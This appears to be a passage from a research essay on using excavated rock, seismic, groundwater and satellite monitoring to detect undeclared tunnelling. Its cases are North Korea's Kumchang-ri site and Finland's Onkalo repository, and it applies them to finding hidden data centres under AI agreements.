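The team spent 20 to 22 May 1999 at the site. Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999), which reprints the State Department's report, describes a large tunnel complex where crews had almost finished digging and nearly all the walls were still bare rock. The team crossed the tunnels several times by routes it chose itself and found no sign that North Korea had ever installed equipment or was hiding part of the complex.

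The report praises North Korea's cooperation, but according to Wit, on the last day soldiers caught an American intelligence analyst sketching wooden barracks, which the rules put off limits. They ended the visit and held the team for hours in a conference room. The Americans had to leave their notebooks behind but could take home the videotapes of the tunnels, so the incident probably did little harm to the evidence.

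The State Department concluded that the site contained no reactor or reprocessing plant, finished or unfinished. According to FAS's summary, the size and layout of the tunnels made them unsuitable for a plutonium-producing reactor and poorly suited to reprocessing. North Korea could still have adapted them with substantial changes, which would have taken years, according to Wit.

Sceptics asked whether North Korea had removed equipment before the team arrived. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Says N. Korea Site Nuclear Free; Perry Visits Pyongyang* reports their argument that satellites had shown more vehicles and people at the site before the visit. The bare walls make this less likely, because builders normally line and wire a tunnel before installing sensitive machinery. James Rubin, the State Department's spokesman, said the work had not reached the stage where anyone would expect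 equipment other than construction machinery.

That answer also limited what the visit could prove about North Korea's intentions, because unfinished tunnels would have been empty whatever their purpose. Rubin said this was why the United States had secured the right to return, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Reassured on Suspect Site as Perry Visits North Korea* (1999). A second team arrived in May 2000 to confirm the first team's work. The team had unhampered access and found the tunnels still empty and unfinished, according to the U.S. State Department's *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility* (2000).

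Neither visit established why North Korea had dug the tunnels. NTI repeats a defector's claim that they ventilated a uranium plant about 30 km away. The claim is hard to believe, because ducts that long would have been a huge project and the visitors reported no such ducts.

### Why the same heap fits many purposes

The heaps at Kumchang-ri did indicate a large excavation, which the American visitors found, but the Defense Intelligence Agency had misjudged its shape and purpose. The same volume of rock can come from one tall reactor hall or from a long network of tunnels, just as the heaps at Pickaxe Mountain could come from tunnels at different depths. The American team determined the shape of the Kumchang-ri excavation by measuring the tunnels, but no outsider has been able to do that in Iran.

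A simple rule of probability explains why better measurements of a heap would not reveal its purpose:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the site is nuclear ÷ chance if it is not)

A missile store and a centrifuge hall of the same size would produce the same heap, so measuring the rock, however accurately, does not change the odds that a site is one rather than the other. At Behjatabad, analysts can date the appearance of each tunnel to within a few months, but one expert told Cook that the site could be a missile base, while the institute would not rule out a nuclear purpose.

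Other evidence can change the probability that a tunnel is nuclear. Suppose one in ten large secret tunnels in a country is nuclear, and a crew with nuclear experience is three times as likely to work on a nuclear tunnel as on any other. Seeing that crew would raise the probability from 10% to 25%. That would justify asking for a visit, but the tunnel would still probably not be nuclear. Dams and a substation would raise the probability further, though many other projects also need water and electricity.

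An undeclared data centre would be harder to rule out than a reactor. The State Department could partly clear Kumchang-ri because its tunnels were the wrong size and shape. Computers can fit in a much wider range of spaces, and companies already run them in old limestone rooms and olivine chambers that nobody designed for the purpose. An inspector who found a dry, empty tunnel could not conclude that it was unsuitable, and the owner could install computers later without producing more spoil.

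The right to return would therefore matter more than the first visit. At Kumchang-ri the United States could ask for a visit every year. But the Agreed Framework collapsed under George W. Bush, and visits that the Clinton administration had planned to other suspicious sites in North Korea never took place.

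## The Onkalo repository: inspectors looking for undeclared digging

Inspectors at Onkalo, Finland's underground repository for spent nuclear fuel, have to rule out secret excavation at a site where crews will keep digging openly. They expect to return regularly for about a century, whereas the American team at Kumchang-ri had three days in the tunnels on its first visit.

Onkalo lies about 430 m below Olkiluoto, an island on Finland's west coast with a nuclear power station. World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026) reports that the government granted an operating licence on 23 October 2026, the first in the world for a used fuel repository. The owner, Posiva, cannot start until STUK, the Finnish nuclear regulator, makes a further inspection. It then plans to bury about 3,300 canisters and close the site in the 2120s. Nuclear News' *Posiva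 begins drilling disposal holes at Finland’s Onkalo repository* (2026) reports that Posiva plans about 100 disposal tunnels with a total length of 35 km.

### What Posiva declares and who checks it

Spent fuel contains plutonium, which a state could use in weapons. Inspectors can recount the fuel in an ordinary store whenever they have doubts, but they can't at Onkalo once a canister is behind clay and concrete. They have to show instead that nobody could have taken the canister out.

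*Effective Access Monitoring at Geological Repositories* (Finch, Horowitz and colleagues, 2019), a study for the US government's Sandia laboratories, considers undeclared tunnels for bringing canisters to the surface and hidden rooms where workers could open canisters or extract plutonium from the fuel. Someone could also tunnel in from outside, so a state bans digging in a restricted zone of rock around its repository.

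Posiva declares the layout of the tunnels and the route the fuel will take. Under the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives the IAEA wider rights of access, it also declares the buildings and the volumes of the underground rooms. According to *Geophysical methods to detect tunnelling at a geological repository site* (Heikkinen, 2021), a report for STUK, inspectors might compare these declarations with the actual tunnels three to six times a year. The layout changes when crews meet unexpected rock, so Posiva has to update its declarations.

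The IAEA, the European Commission and STUK all inspect the site. According to the bulletin of ESARDA (2018), a European association for research on nuclear inspections, STUK has direct access and is in practice present full time. STUK also has contacts in the other Finnish authorities that license construction. International inspectors have neither advantage, so they depend more on instruments.

### The rock from Onkalo

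*ONKALO excavation completed*, an article by the contractor YIT, gives the total excavation as about 550,000 m³ of bedrock. This is probably the in-situ volume, and it is 10% more than the 500,000 m³ example complex. YIT attributes about 250,000 m³ of the total to making room for the disposal tunnels. But the five tunnels it dug are each 330 m long and, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Posiva begins excavation of final deposition tunnels for final repository*, about 4.5 m high and 3.5 m wide, so their combined volume is only about 26,000 m³. Most of the rest presumably came from the larger tunnels leading to them and from technical rooms.

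A disposal tunnel of the maximum length, 350 m, has a volume of about 5,500 m³, or 1% of the excavation so far. All 35 km of disposal tunnels would produce about 550,000 m³, so Posiva still has to remove about as much rock as it has already removed.

The ESARDA bulletin mentions a spoil piling area on the site, from which ditches carry water to the sea, but doesn't give the heap's volume or the amount of rock reused. Finch and colleagues describe a typical arrangement in a model repository based on Finnish, Swedish, Canadian and American designs. A hoist lifts the rock up a shaft, and a conveyor or vehicles take it through the security fence to a heap outside. Some of the rock later goes back underground as crushed backfill.

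They worry that this route could be used for smuggling, because a hoist strong enough for rock could also lift a 24-tonne canister hidden in the rubble. They therefore recommend cameras and radiation detectors at the top of the shaft.

### Locating blasts by their vibrations

Posiva uses 18 automatic stations to record vibrations in the rock, a method called microseismic monitoring. Waves from a blast reach nearer stations sooner, and analysts calculate its position from the differences in arrival time. The waves travel through hard rock at roughly 5.5 km a second, so a timing error of one millisecond corresponds to about 5.5 m.

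Elias Pentti, a consultant, and Olli Okko of STUK assessed the results in the ESARDA bulletin. Most of the events near the repository in 2010 were blasts on the lowest straight section of the access ramp. Plotted by date, these blasts show the crews' progress along the ramp. The network also recorded construction work at the surface. *Geophysical Methods To Exclude Undeclared Activities At A Geological Repository* (Okko and Heikkinen, 2021) reports that the network can detect and locate blasts several kilometres away.

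A state might try to hide undeclared blasts by firing them at the same time as declared ones. Pentti and Okko cite an earlier Posiva study that found the network could distinguish the two. In the same study, the network also detected raise boring, in which a rotating head cuts a shaft upwards.

Boring is still harder to monitor than blasting. Pentti and Okko conclude that the method is reliable only for blasts, while Okko and Heikkinen write that experienced specialists can also locate a tunnel boring machine. But traffic, drilling and hammering in the declared tunnels make so much noise that routine monitoring can cover only the blasts. A crew that cut or split the rock without explosives would be more likely to escape notice, though it would probably dig more slowly.

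The stations also save data only when the vibration meets certain criteria, so a blast too weak to trigger them leaves no recording for analysts to examine later. Analysts could also mistake small natural earthquakes for blasting, because the earthquakes can cluster along a fracture and resemble a line of blasts.

### Water pressure in deep boreholes

Digging can also drain water from the surrounding rock. Posiva has almost 60 deep boreholes at Olkiluoto, some of them 1 km deep, and has used inflatable seals to divide most of them into sections. Instruments in more than 200 sections measure the hydraulic head every hour. The head is the height to which water from that section would rise in an open pipe, so it falls when water leaks into a tunnel.

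In the summer of 2008, crews on the access ramp drilled a narrow pilot hole into a zone of fractured rock, and water leaked from it for more than two weeks. The hydraulic head fell by about 8.5 m in a borehole section 230 m away, by 1 m in one 900 m away, and by 1.6 m in one 1,000 m away. In July 2009, a leak from a hole in one of the shafts lowered the head by almost 20 m in three sections within about 12 hours. The head in other sections of the same boreholes changed much less or not at all.

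These results show that the method can detect a leak 1,000 m away. Its main weakness is that a tunnel that stayed in solid rock might have no effect on any of the boreholes, because water moves easily along the fractured zones but hardly at all through the solid rock between them. Analysts also can't work out the distance to a leak from the size of the fall alone, since the fall was larger at 1,000 m than at 900 m. They can make a rough estimate if several sections respond.

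The method works however the crew digs, and the drop usually lasts at least a couple of days, so a brief instrument fault is unlikely to hide it. The 2008 leak came from a pilot hole, so a secret crew would risk detection even by drilling ahead to look for water. But declared work at Onkalo has caused dozens of similar drops, so inspectors would have to check each one against known leaks before treating it as suspicious.

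Temperature measurements reveal digging much more slowly. In 2009 and 2010, the ramp passed within about 20 m of a borehole at one depth and 35 m at another. Posiva found clear temperature changes at those depths in 2015. A secret tunnel could be finished long before temperature measurements revealed it.

### Land-use records and satellite images

Posiva photographs Olkiluoto from the air every two years and keeps a continuous record of new roads and buildings. It also maintains a map of the main use of each 50 m square on the island. Pentti and Okko think inspectors could use this material to supplement satellite images when they check the declared surface works.

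The map would be a poor record of spoil, because a square already listed as spoil storage keeps its category when the heap grows. A layer 10 m deep over one square contains 25,000 m³ of placed rock, which would come from a hole of about 19,000 m³. Inspectors would also need height measurements.

In an early study for STUK, *Use of satellite and airborne remote sensing in the safequards*, Häme (2003) rated satellites most useful for detecting undeclared buildings, roads and quarrying. He judged continuous traffic monitoring unfeasible at the level of detail required. He recommended radar as the main instrument and a first set of images taken before digging began.

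Satellites now photograph sites much more often. In *Safeguarding Geological Repositories Using Geophysical Monitoring and Satellite Imagery*, Niemeyer and Okko (2018) write that frequent images can show things an inspector on the ground might miss. They also consider drones. At Pickaxe Mountain, CSIS used radar to infer heavier road use over several months, but could not count trucks. Häme's judgement about continuous monitoring therefore still holds for satellites, but it is now realistic to use them to sample the traffic.

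Suppose a site has 100 truck movements in a ten-hour day and each truck spends two minutes on a visible stretch of road. A photograph taken at a random moment would show a truck about one time in three. Sixty sharp photographs in a month would show about 20 trucks, with a random error of roughly 22%. An analyst could notice that traffic had doubled but not that it had grown by a tenth. At a declared site, a camera at the gate would count every truck.

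### Searching behind the tunnel walls

Laser scanners measure the declared rooms accurately but cannot detect anything behind the walls. To look there, surveyors need instruments that work through rock. Okko and Heikkinen give the approximate ranges of these instruments from a tunnel or borehole.

| Survey | What it can detect | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Magnetic, gravity and electrical | Iron supports, empty spaces and conductive structures | 10–60 m at most |
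| Ground-penetrating radar | Reflections from tunnel walls | Some tens of metres at best |
| Seismic reflection | Reflections from tunnel walls | Several hundred metres |

An IAEA expert group has considered radar for finding hidden rooms. But radar does not work through metal supports or in rock that conducts electricity, and Okko and Heikkinen advise using other methods at Olkiluoto because radar waves do not penetrate far into the rock there. Seismic reflection reaches farther, but it requires many sensors in contact with the rock, time to process the data, and specialists to interpret it.

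All these surveys produce false alarms, because a natural fracture can look much like a tunnel wall. A mining company would drill through the rock to check, but inspectors at Onkalo can't, because a new borehole could give groundwater a path to the fuel. Their best option is to survey the rock early, repeat the survey and investigate only what has changed. They can't repeat it from inside a disposal tunnel once workers have filled the tunnel.

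Searching from the surface is no substitute because, according to Okko and Heikkinen, individual hidden rooms are too small and too deep to find that way. They cite a Swedish modelling study of an abandoned repository down to 500 m, which found that only seismic reflection might reveal the tunnel network, though not its detailed layout.

### Which methods inspectors already use

STUK's review found that microseismic monitoring was the only part of Posiva's programme already used for nuclear inspections. Pentti and Okko concluded that water pressure and land-use records were also relevant, and that STUK could easily add them because Posiva already reports the results for other purposes. They dismissed groundwater chemistry as too slow and ambiguous.

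*Safeguards Usability of Monitoring for Safety at the Olkiluoto Repository Site*, by Okko, Heikkinen and colleagues, explains that Posiva also includes the blast locations, though no rule requires it to, in the design updates that go to the European Commission and then to the IAEA. The IAEA has been more cautious about using such data. *Verifying Spent Nuclear Fuel in Deep Geological Repositories*, Lam Redondo's 2023 article in the agency's own magazine, said only that seismic monitoring "could" help reduce inspections.

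One reason to treat the data with caution is that they come from the company under inspection. Okko and Heikkinen argue that a second set of instruments would waste money, since the results are public and the IAEA can review how Finland produced them. This is reasonable in Finland, where an independent regulator is on site and the reports are public. Elsewhere, the argument would face the same problem as state-run spoil records.

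Okko and Heikkinen see geophysics mainly as a way to support the conclusion that nobody has dug a secret tunnel, and do not expect it to prove that someone has. They want regular or short-notice inspections to rule out misuse. Digging a tunnel to the repository through the surrounding rock would take long enough that monitoring could give several months' warning.

### How a rock balance would work

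A rock balance could provide a check that does not depend on vibrations or water. At Onkalo, inspectors would also have to count the rock returned as backfill:

undeclared volume = in-situ volume of rock (in heaps + taken away + returned as backfill) − scanned volume of declared rooms

Suppose all the rock from Onkalo lies in one compacted heap of 715,000 m³. If inspectors assume that placed rock takes up 1.30 times its in-situ volume, they calculate an excavated volume of 550,000 m³, which matches the declaration. If the true factor is 1.25, the excavated volume is 572,000 m³. With a 4% error in the factor, inspectors would miss an undeclared chamber of 22,000 m³, as large as four disposal tunnels.

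Weighing the rock helps, but it also introduces errors. The table shows how much excavation each error could hide if the inspectors still calculated a volume of 550,000 m³.

| Error | Hidden volume | Disposal tunnels |
|---|---|---|
| Placed factor is 1.25, not 1.30 | 22,000 m³ | 4 |
| Density is 2.65 t/m³, not 2.70 | 10,000 m³ | 2 |
| Inspectors deduct 1% for water from dry rock | 6,000 m³ | 1 |
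| Records omit 2% of the loads | 11,000 m³ | 2 |

The hidden chamber of 22,000 m³ would be a little smaller than the two Intacture halls in northern Italy. At Intacture's ratio of space to power, it would hold a data centre of about 2 MW, or perhaps 20 MW with denser equipment. The 500,000 m³ example complex would almost double the heap. A rock balance at a site like Onkalo could therefore reveal a large hidden data centre but could easily miss a small one.

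Inspectors could not rely on drawings for the volume of the declared rooms, because blasting usually removes a little more rock than planned. Removing an extra 10 cm from the roof and both walls of a disposal tunnel increases the tunnel's volume by 8%.

As in a working mine, inspectors would do better to calculate the balance every year. Posiva will dig about one disposal tunnel a year on average, and 4% of a tunnel is only 220 m³. But if the assumed factor is wrong in the same direction every year, a builder could hide 220 m³ a year, or 22,000 m³ over a century. To prevent this, inspectors would have to measure the density of the heap instead of relying on a table.

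As at SubTropolis, a builder could also leave the rock from secret digging underground. One disposal tunnel could hold the loose rubble from a chamber of about 3,400 m³. Posiva plans to fill its disposal tunnels with bentonite, a clay that swells when wet, so inspectors who watched the filling would notice rubble instead of clay.

### Whether any inspectorate uses one

The published studies by STUK, Sandia and ESARDA discussed above and the IAEA's 2023 article do not report or propose a rock balance at Onkalo. The IAEA's expert groups have produced several longer reports on repositories, which could contain such a proposal.

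The closest existing practice is to check only the excavated spaces. Heikkinen describes inspections that compare the geometric volume of these spaces with the declared data. This would reveal a room that was larger than declared, but not a separate room the inspectors had not been shown.

Finch and colleagues considered weighing loads at the excavation shaft but advised against it because a scale can't distinguish rock from a canister. That objection concerns smuggling and would not apply to a rock balance, which needs only the total weight. To check that a load of rock as heavy as a canister would fit in the hoist, they assumed that solid pieces fill 30 to 50% of the space in broken rock. At the usual 60% swell for hard rock, the pieces fill about 63%. Their assumption was accurate enough for checking the size of the hoist but would be far too inaccurate for a rock balance.

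Nuclear inspectors may have had little reason to develop the idea of a rock balance. A passage 3 m wide, 3 m high and 500 m long could be big enough to move a canister through, yet it would add only 4,500 m³ to the rock from Onkalo, less than 1%. A large hidden data centre would need far more space, so a rock balance suits that search better than the one Onkalo's inspectors are preparing for.

### What inspectors would lack at an undeclared site

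Posiva studied Olkiluoto for more than 15 years before it began digging in 2004, and some measurements started more than a decade before the excavation. Inspectors therefore know how the rock and groundwater behaved before the digging. At an undeclared site, they would have no such baseline, and no boreholes or tunnels from which to survey the surrounding rock. If they found a heap of excavated rock, they would have no declared volume to compare it with.

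Inspectors could not extend Onkalo's instruments to a whole country. If each seismic station covered a circle 5 km in radius, Finland's 304,000 km² of land would need almost 4,000 stations, even with no overlap. The real number would be several times higher, because analysts need recordings from several stations to locate a blast. Stations can detect large blasts from much farther away, but they also detect those from ordinary quarries and mines, and at that distance they could not show which blasts were used to dig a secret hall.

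The Additional Protocol extends the IAEA's search for undeclared nuclear activity to the whole state, but it does not provide for geophysical surveys. In the 1990s, UN inspectors used magnetic, gravity, radar and seismic instruments at remote sites in Iraq to look for buried metal objects. They had special powers because Iraq was not cooperating, but they still needed to know where to look. Okko and Heikkinen observe that a secret tunnel is usually hard to detect directly, and that the builders' intentions, new infrastructure and the tunnel's effects are more likely to reveal it.

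## AI agreements: proposals for finding buried data centres

Okko and Heikkinen observed that a secret tunnel is hard to detect directly, and the same is true of a buried data centre. Researchers who design AI agreements mostly plan to track the chips instead of searching for the excavation. They have studied surface buildings much more closely than underground sites.

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* concludes that a state is more likely to hide a data centre underground, or in an ordinary-looking industrial building, than on the seabed. One reason is that staff could still reach the machines to repair them. The digging might also look like ordinary mining or civil engineering, so inspectors could see the spoil without suspecting a data centre.

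### Methods for detecting underground construction

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart propose detecting underground construction with methods that intelligence agencies already have, which measure physical effects such as vibration. They think these methods could make it harder to build an underground data centre in secret, but warn that the methods may not distinguish a data centre from other underground works. Examining spoil has the same limitation, since rock excavated for a data centre looks like rock from a road tunnel.

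Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that the sensors have to be near the suspected site. Inspectors could use them to confirm a suspicion, perhaps by detecting the vibration of cooling fans and compressors, but not to search a whole country.

Other proposals rely on signs above ground. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests satellite images, infrared sensors, electricity data and customs records. The United Nations Scientific Advisory Board's brief *verification of frontier ai* (2025) describes large-scale computing as easier to detect than data and algorithms, which fit on a disk, because it needs so much equipment. Computing can still be hard to find inside a mountain.

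None of these papers reports a test of whether spoil can reveal a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten sort the detection methods in eight proposals for AI agreements into eight categories, from satellites to whistleblower protection. Only Scher and Thiergart's proposal includes geophysical sensing, and there is no category for excavated rock. The evidence that spoil could help find data centres therefore comes from tunnels, mines and suspected nuclear sites.

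### The case for tracking chips

Scher and Thiergart give three reasons for tracking AI chips rather than searching for data centres. One is that a state may not need a large data centre. Developers can already train a single model across several sites, so 20 sites with 5,000 chips each might do the work of one site with 100,000. Even if this cost 30% more, a government could afford it.

Each of those sites would draw about 6 MW, which is as much as 5,500 American homes and matches the capacity of Intacture, the Italian mine data centre. If each site also involved the same volume of rock as Intacture, 63,000 m³, inspectors would be looking for 20 excavations of that size instead of one of 1.26 million m³.

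Their second reason is that an AI agreement would restrict only AI, and most data centres do other work. When Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024, AI used less than 20% of data centres' electricity. The share has probably grown since, but a search for buildings would still find many irrelevant ones. Some would hold government secrets, and states would resist visits to them.

The third reason is that few companies can make the chips. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 relevant fabrication plants, so inspectors could record new chips at the factory and track them from there.

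Tracking new chips does not cover those already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, of which public information links 15.7 million to an owner. They think investigators could trace most of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. That is enough to fill many hidden sites, so inspectors would still have to search for buildings when an agreement began. If they tracked every new chip from then on, they would not need to search for buildings completed later.

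Scher and Thiergart conclude that an agreement would benefit from monitoring both chips and construction, but expect chip tracking to be more reliable. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, also build their plans around chips. They expect satellites and intelligence to show another state's activities only in broad terms, such as its investment in computing and power. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft on the forum LessWrong, leaves hidden data centres out of its design but calls them "a very important, upstream problem".

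### Hidden sites in the six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, divides verification into two jobs. Inspectors must check that a state uses its declared computers as it claims, and that it has no large undeclared ones. The paper proposes six layers of checks, each largely independent of the others:

- security features built into the chips
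- devices that record the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure power use and other physical signals
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

To find hidden data centres, the technical layers would mainly track each chip from manufacture to destruction, or lock chips and servers so that they work only under approved conditions. The last three layers depend largely on people revealing the site, deliberately or by accident. Baker and colleagues class satellite images and inspections of suspect sites as supplementary, because they either cover too little on their own or would not stop a determined state. A search for spoil would also be supplementary.

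Supplementary methods could still matter a great deal in the early years of an agreement, because much of the technology for the first three layers does not exist yet. A state that wants to cheat will also choose the route least likely to expose it. If inspectors had a 95% chance of catching misuse at a declared site but only a 40% chance of finding a hidden one, the state would use a hidden site, and the chance of catching it would be roughly 40%.

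Baker and colleagues expect an underground site to cost more than an ordinary building and to involve more accomplices, any of whom might reveal it. Whistleblower programmes usually focus on engineers and data centre staff, but haulage workers could also be useful. A driver can notice that far more rock is coming out than a tunnel of the declared size would produce, even without knowing what the tunnel is for.

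### The thresholds of 10,000 and 100,000 chips

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate how small a data centre can be before inspectors are likely to miss it. They measure size in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. The table gives their estimates for sites that nobody has tried to hide.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible cooling equipment | Likely to be found? |
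|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plants | Mostly |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those at hospitals and hotels | Much less often |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | No |

They write that if a state does try to hide its sites, nobody can rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although one at the top of that range would be hard to conceal. They add that this range is very uncertain, partly because intelligence agencies may have methods unknown to the public.

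The figure of 10,000 depends on satellites being able to see the cooling equipment. A data centre of that size fits into about 2,000 m². Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 m² have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a row of towers beside a small building is unusual.

The other support for the figure is a small test by Joshua Clymer, who built a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. It found every data centre above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four below that size. Those four had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The test included nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the program's true limit could lie anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their threshold is based on a single analysis and that more effort might reveal smaller sites.

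Also, 10,000 H100-equivalents correspond to 10 MW only if the chips are H100s. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computing chips deliver per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. After four years at that rate, a 10 MW site would hold about 65,000 H100-equivalents. Its cooling equipment would look much the same, because cooling depends on power.

The threshold is a poor guide to buried sites or their spoil. An underground data centre must release its heat somewhere, but, like Lefdal in Norway, it may have no visible building for a program to recognise. A cavern too small for its cooling to attract attention could still produce thousands of truckloads of rock.

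### How much rock the thresholds imply

The ratios for Intacture (10,500 m³ per megawatt) and Lefdal (1,000 m³ per megawatt, excluding roads and plant) give a rough range for the amount of digging. The table applies both to new caverns in rock that weighs 2.7 tonnes per cubic metre.

| Site | In-situ volume | 27-tonne truckloads | Area of a heap 10 m deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW, Lefdal ratio | 10,000 m³ | 1,000 | 0.13 ha |
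| 10 MW, Intacture ratio | 105,000 m³ | 10,500 | 1.4 ha |
| 100 MW, Lefdal ratio | 100,000 m³ | 10,000 | 1.3 ha |
| 100 MW, Intacture ratio | 1,050,000 m³ | 105,000 | 14 ha |

A densely packed 100 MW site could thus produce about as much rock as a spacious 10 MW one. An inspector who measured 100,000 m³ of excavation would know that the space could hold a significant data centre, but not whether the data centre exceeded a chip limit. Better chips increase this uncertainty.

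Spoil is therefore most useful for finding very large new sites. It would not help enforce the strictest limits under discussion. One draft agreement in Koopmanschap and Barten's survey sets its monitoring threshold at 16 H100s, which fit in two servers. Spoil would also not reveal a data centre in an existing mine that needed no new digging.

### When spoil can give a warning

Builders have to dig a cavern before they can install chips in it, so spoil can appear years before a data centre starts work. At Intacture, roughly two years passed between the end of digging and the opening. The length of the warning depends on when someone recognises the heap:

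warning time = digging time left + time to fit out the site

The 500,000 m³ example complex would take about four years to dig. If inspectors recognised the heap after one year, and fitting out took another year after the digging ended, they would have four years' warning. At the same rate of digging, 500 m³ a day, a 105,000 m³ site would take only ten months. Inspectors who noticed it halfway through the digging would have about 17 months. Negotiating access to Kumchang-ri took almost six months, and a negotiation of that length would use up about a third of the 17 months.

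They get this warning only if digging starts after monitoring begins. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* describes the same limit for undersea cables, where work completed before monitoring starts leaves nothing distinctive for satellites to see. If a state dug its cavern a few years before an agreement, inspectors could still search archived images for the heap. They might find the right mountain, but the chips could already be running.

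The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* shows how archived images can be used to check a builder's claims. In April 2025, the Emirati company Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data centre in Ajman were complete. An image from earlier that month showed that parts of the foundations were still missing, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. An inspector could similarly compare the date a state gives for the start of a tunnel with the date of the first image showing its spoil.

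The same study finds that satellite photographs are poorly suited to discovering unknown data centres. The Ajman data centre was easy to follow because Khazna had announced it and because it stands on the surface, where the foundations, frame and roof can be seen as they are built. At an underground site, most of those stages would be hidden, so the spoil, the portal and the work yard would matter more.

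The best preparation for searching a whole country would be a detailed elevation survey made before the agreement takes effect, ideally before negotiations begin. Otherwise a state could dig during the negotiations, and the survey would record the new heap of rock as part of the baseline.

### Following up a suspicious heap

Baker and colleagues propose escalating responses to ambiguous evidence. Inspectors would first ask the state for an explanation, then investigate the particular site or organisation, then ask for more intrusive checks than the agreement normally allows. In serious cases, they could demand that the state switch off some of its computers during the investigation, or other states could impose partial penalties. The paper also cites an arms control study that recommended a permanent commission of experts to settle such questions promptly.

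Asking a state where a fill came from takes little effort, and inspectors can check the answer against the fill's volume. Suppose they find 650,000 m³ of compacted fill, and the state says it came from a 3 km road tunnel with a cross-section of 60 m². That tunnel would account for only 180,000 m³ of excavated rock. Depending on the placed factor (the volume of compacted fill per cubic metre of rock excavated), the fill would have required excavating 455,000 to 565,000 m³, so at least 275,000 m³ needs another explanation. The extra rock may have come from ventilation halls and access tunnels, for example, which the state could document with plans and haulage records.

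While they wait for a reply, inspectors can look for evidence of whether a cavern houses a data centre or something else. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) suggests monitoring purchases of the equipment that data centres need. Inspectors could also look for new power lines or cooling-water pipes, especially ones that seem too large for the cavern's declared purpose.

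Maintenance staff might reveal a site already in use. Meta's training run for Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, according to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have about 47 a day. Software can deal with some of these, but technicians would have to be on hand for the rest. Regular shifts of workers at a supposedly disused tunnel would be a reason to visit.

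A visit can show what is in the tunnel that day. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing a facility with its declared plans during construction, as at Onkalo. This would let inspectors measure underground rooms before walls and equipment hid them. If inspectors found the tunnel empty, they would need the right to return, as the Americans did at Kumchang-ri.

If the state refuses a visit, an agreement could treat the refusal as a breach. Ordering the state to switch off its declared computers would be a poor response to a suspicious heap of rock, because it would be expensive and would leave any hidden site running.

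### The cost of false alarms

Most suspicious excavations will turn out to be mines, transport tunnels, hydropower stations or military stores. Suppose a country starts 200 large excavations in a year, one of them for a hidden data centre. Suppose also that inspectors know of two further signs, such as an unexplained power line and purchases of cooling equipment. Each accompanies 80% of buried data centres and 10% of other excavations, independently of the other. If a visit takes four inspectors two weeks and each inspector works 44 weeks a year, the choice looks like this:

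| Excavations visited | Visits a year | Chance of visiting the data centre | Full-time inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 200 | 100% | 36 |
| Those with a power line | 21 | 80% | 4 |
| Those with both signs | 3 | 64% | 0.5 |

Waiting for one further sign would save about 180 visits but would miss the data centre one time in five. Waiting for both would miss it more than one time in three. These percentages are invented, but relying on any imperfect sign involves the same trade-off between saving visits and missing the data centre. Even 36 inspectors would cost little compared with a large AI data centre, so their salaries would not be the main obstacle to visiting every site.

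The political difficulties would be greater. Mine owners would lose working time and have to show outsiders their plans, and governments would suspect the inspectors of spying. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes the same problem in the Cold War talks on banning nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, and the inspections needed to check could also have been used for spying. The two governments disagreed about the number of inspections, and each based its figure on a political judgement about how much doubt it could accept. They never agreed on a complete ban, and the treaty they signed in 1963 left out underground tests.
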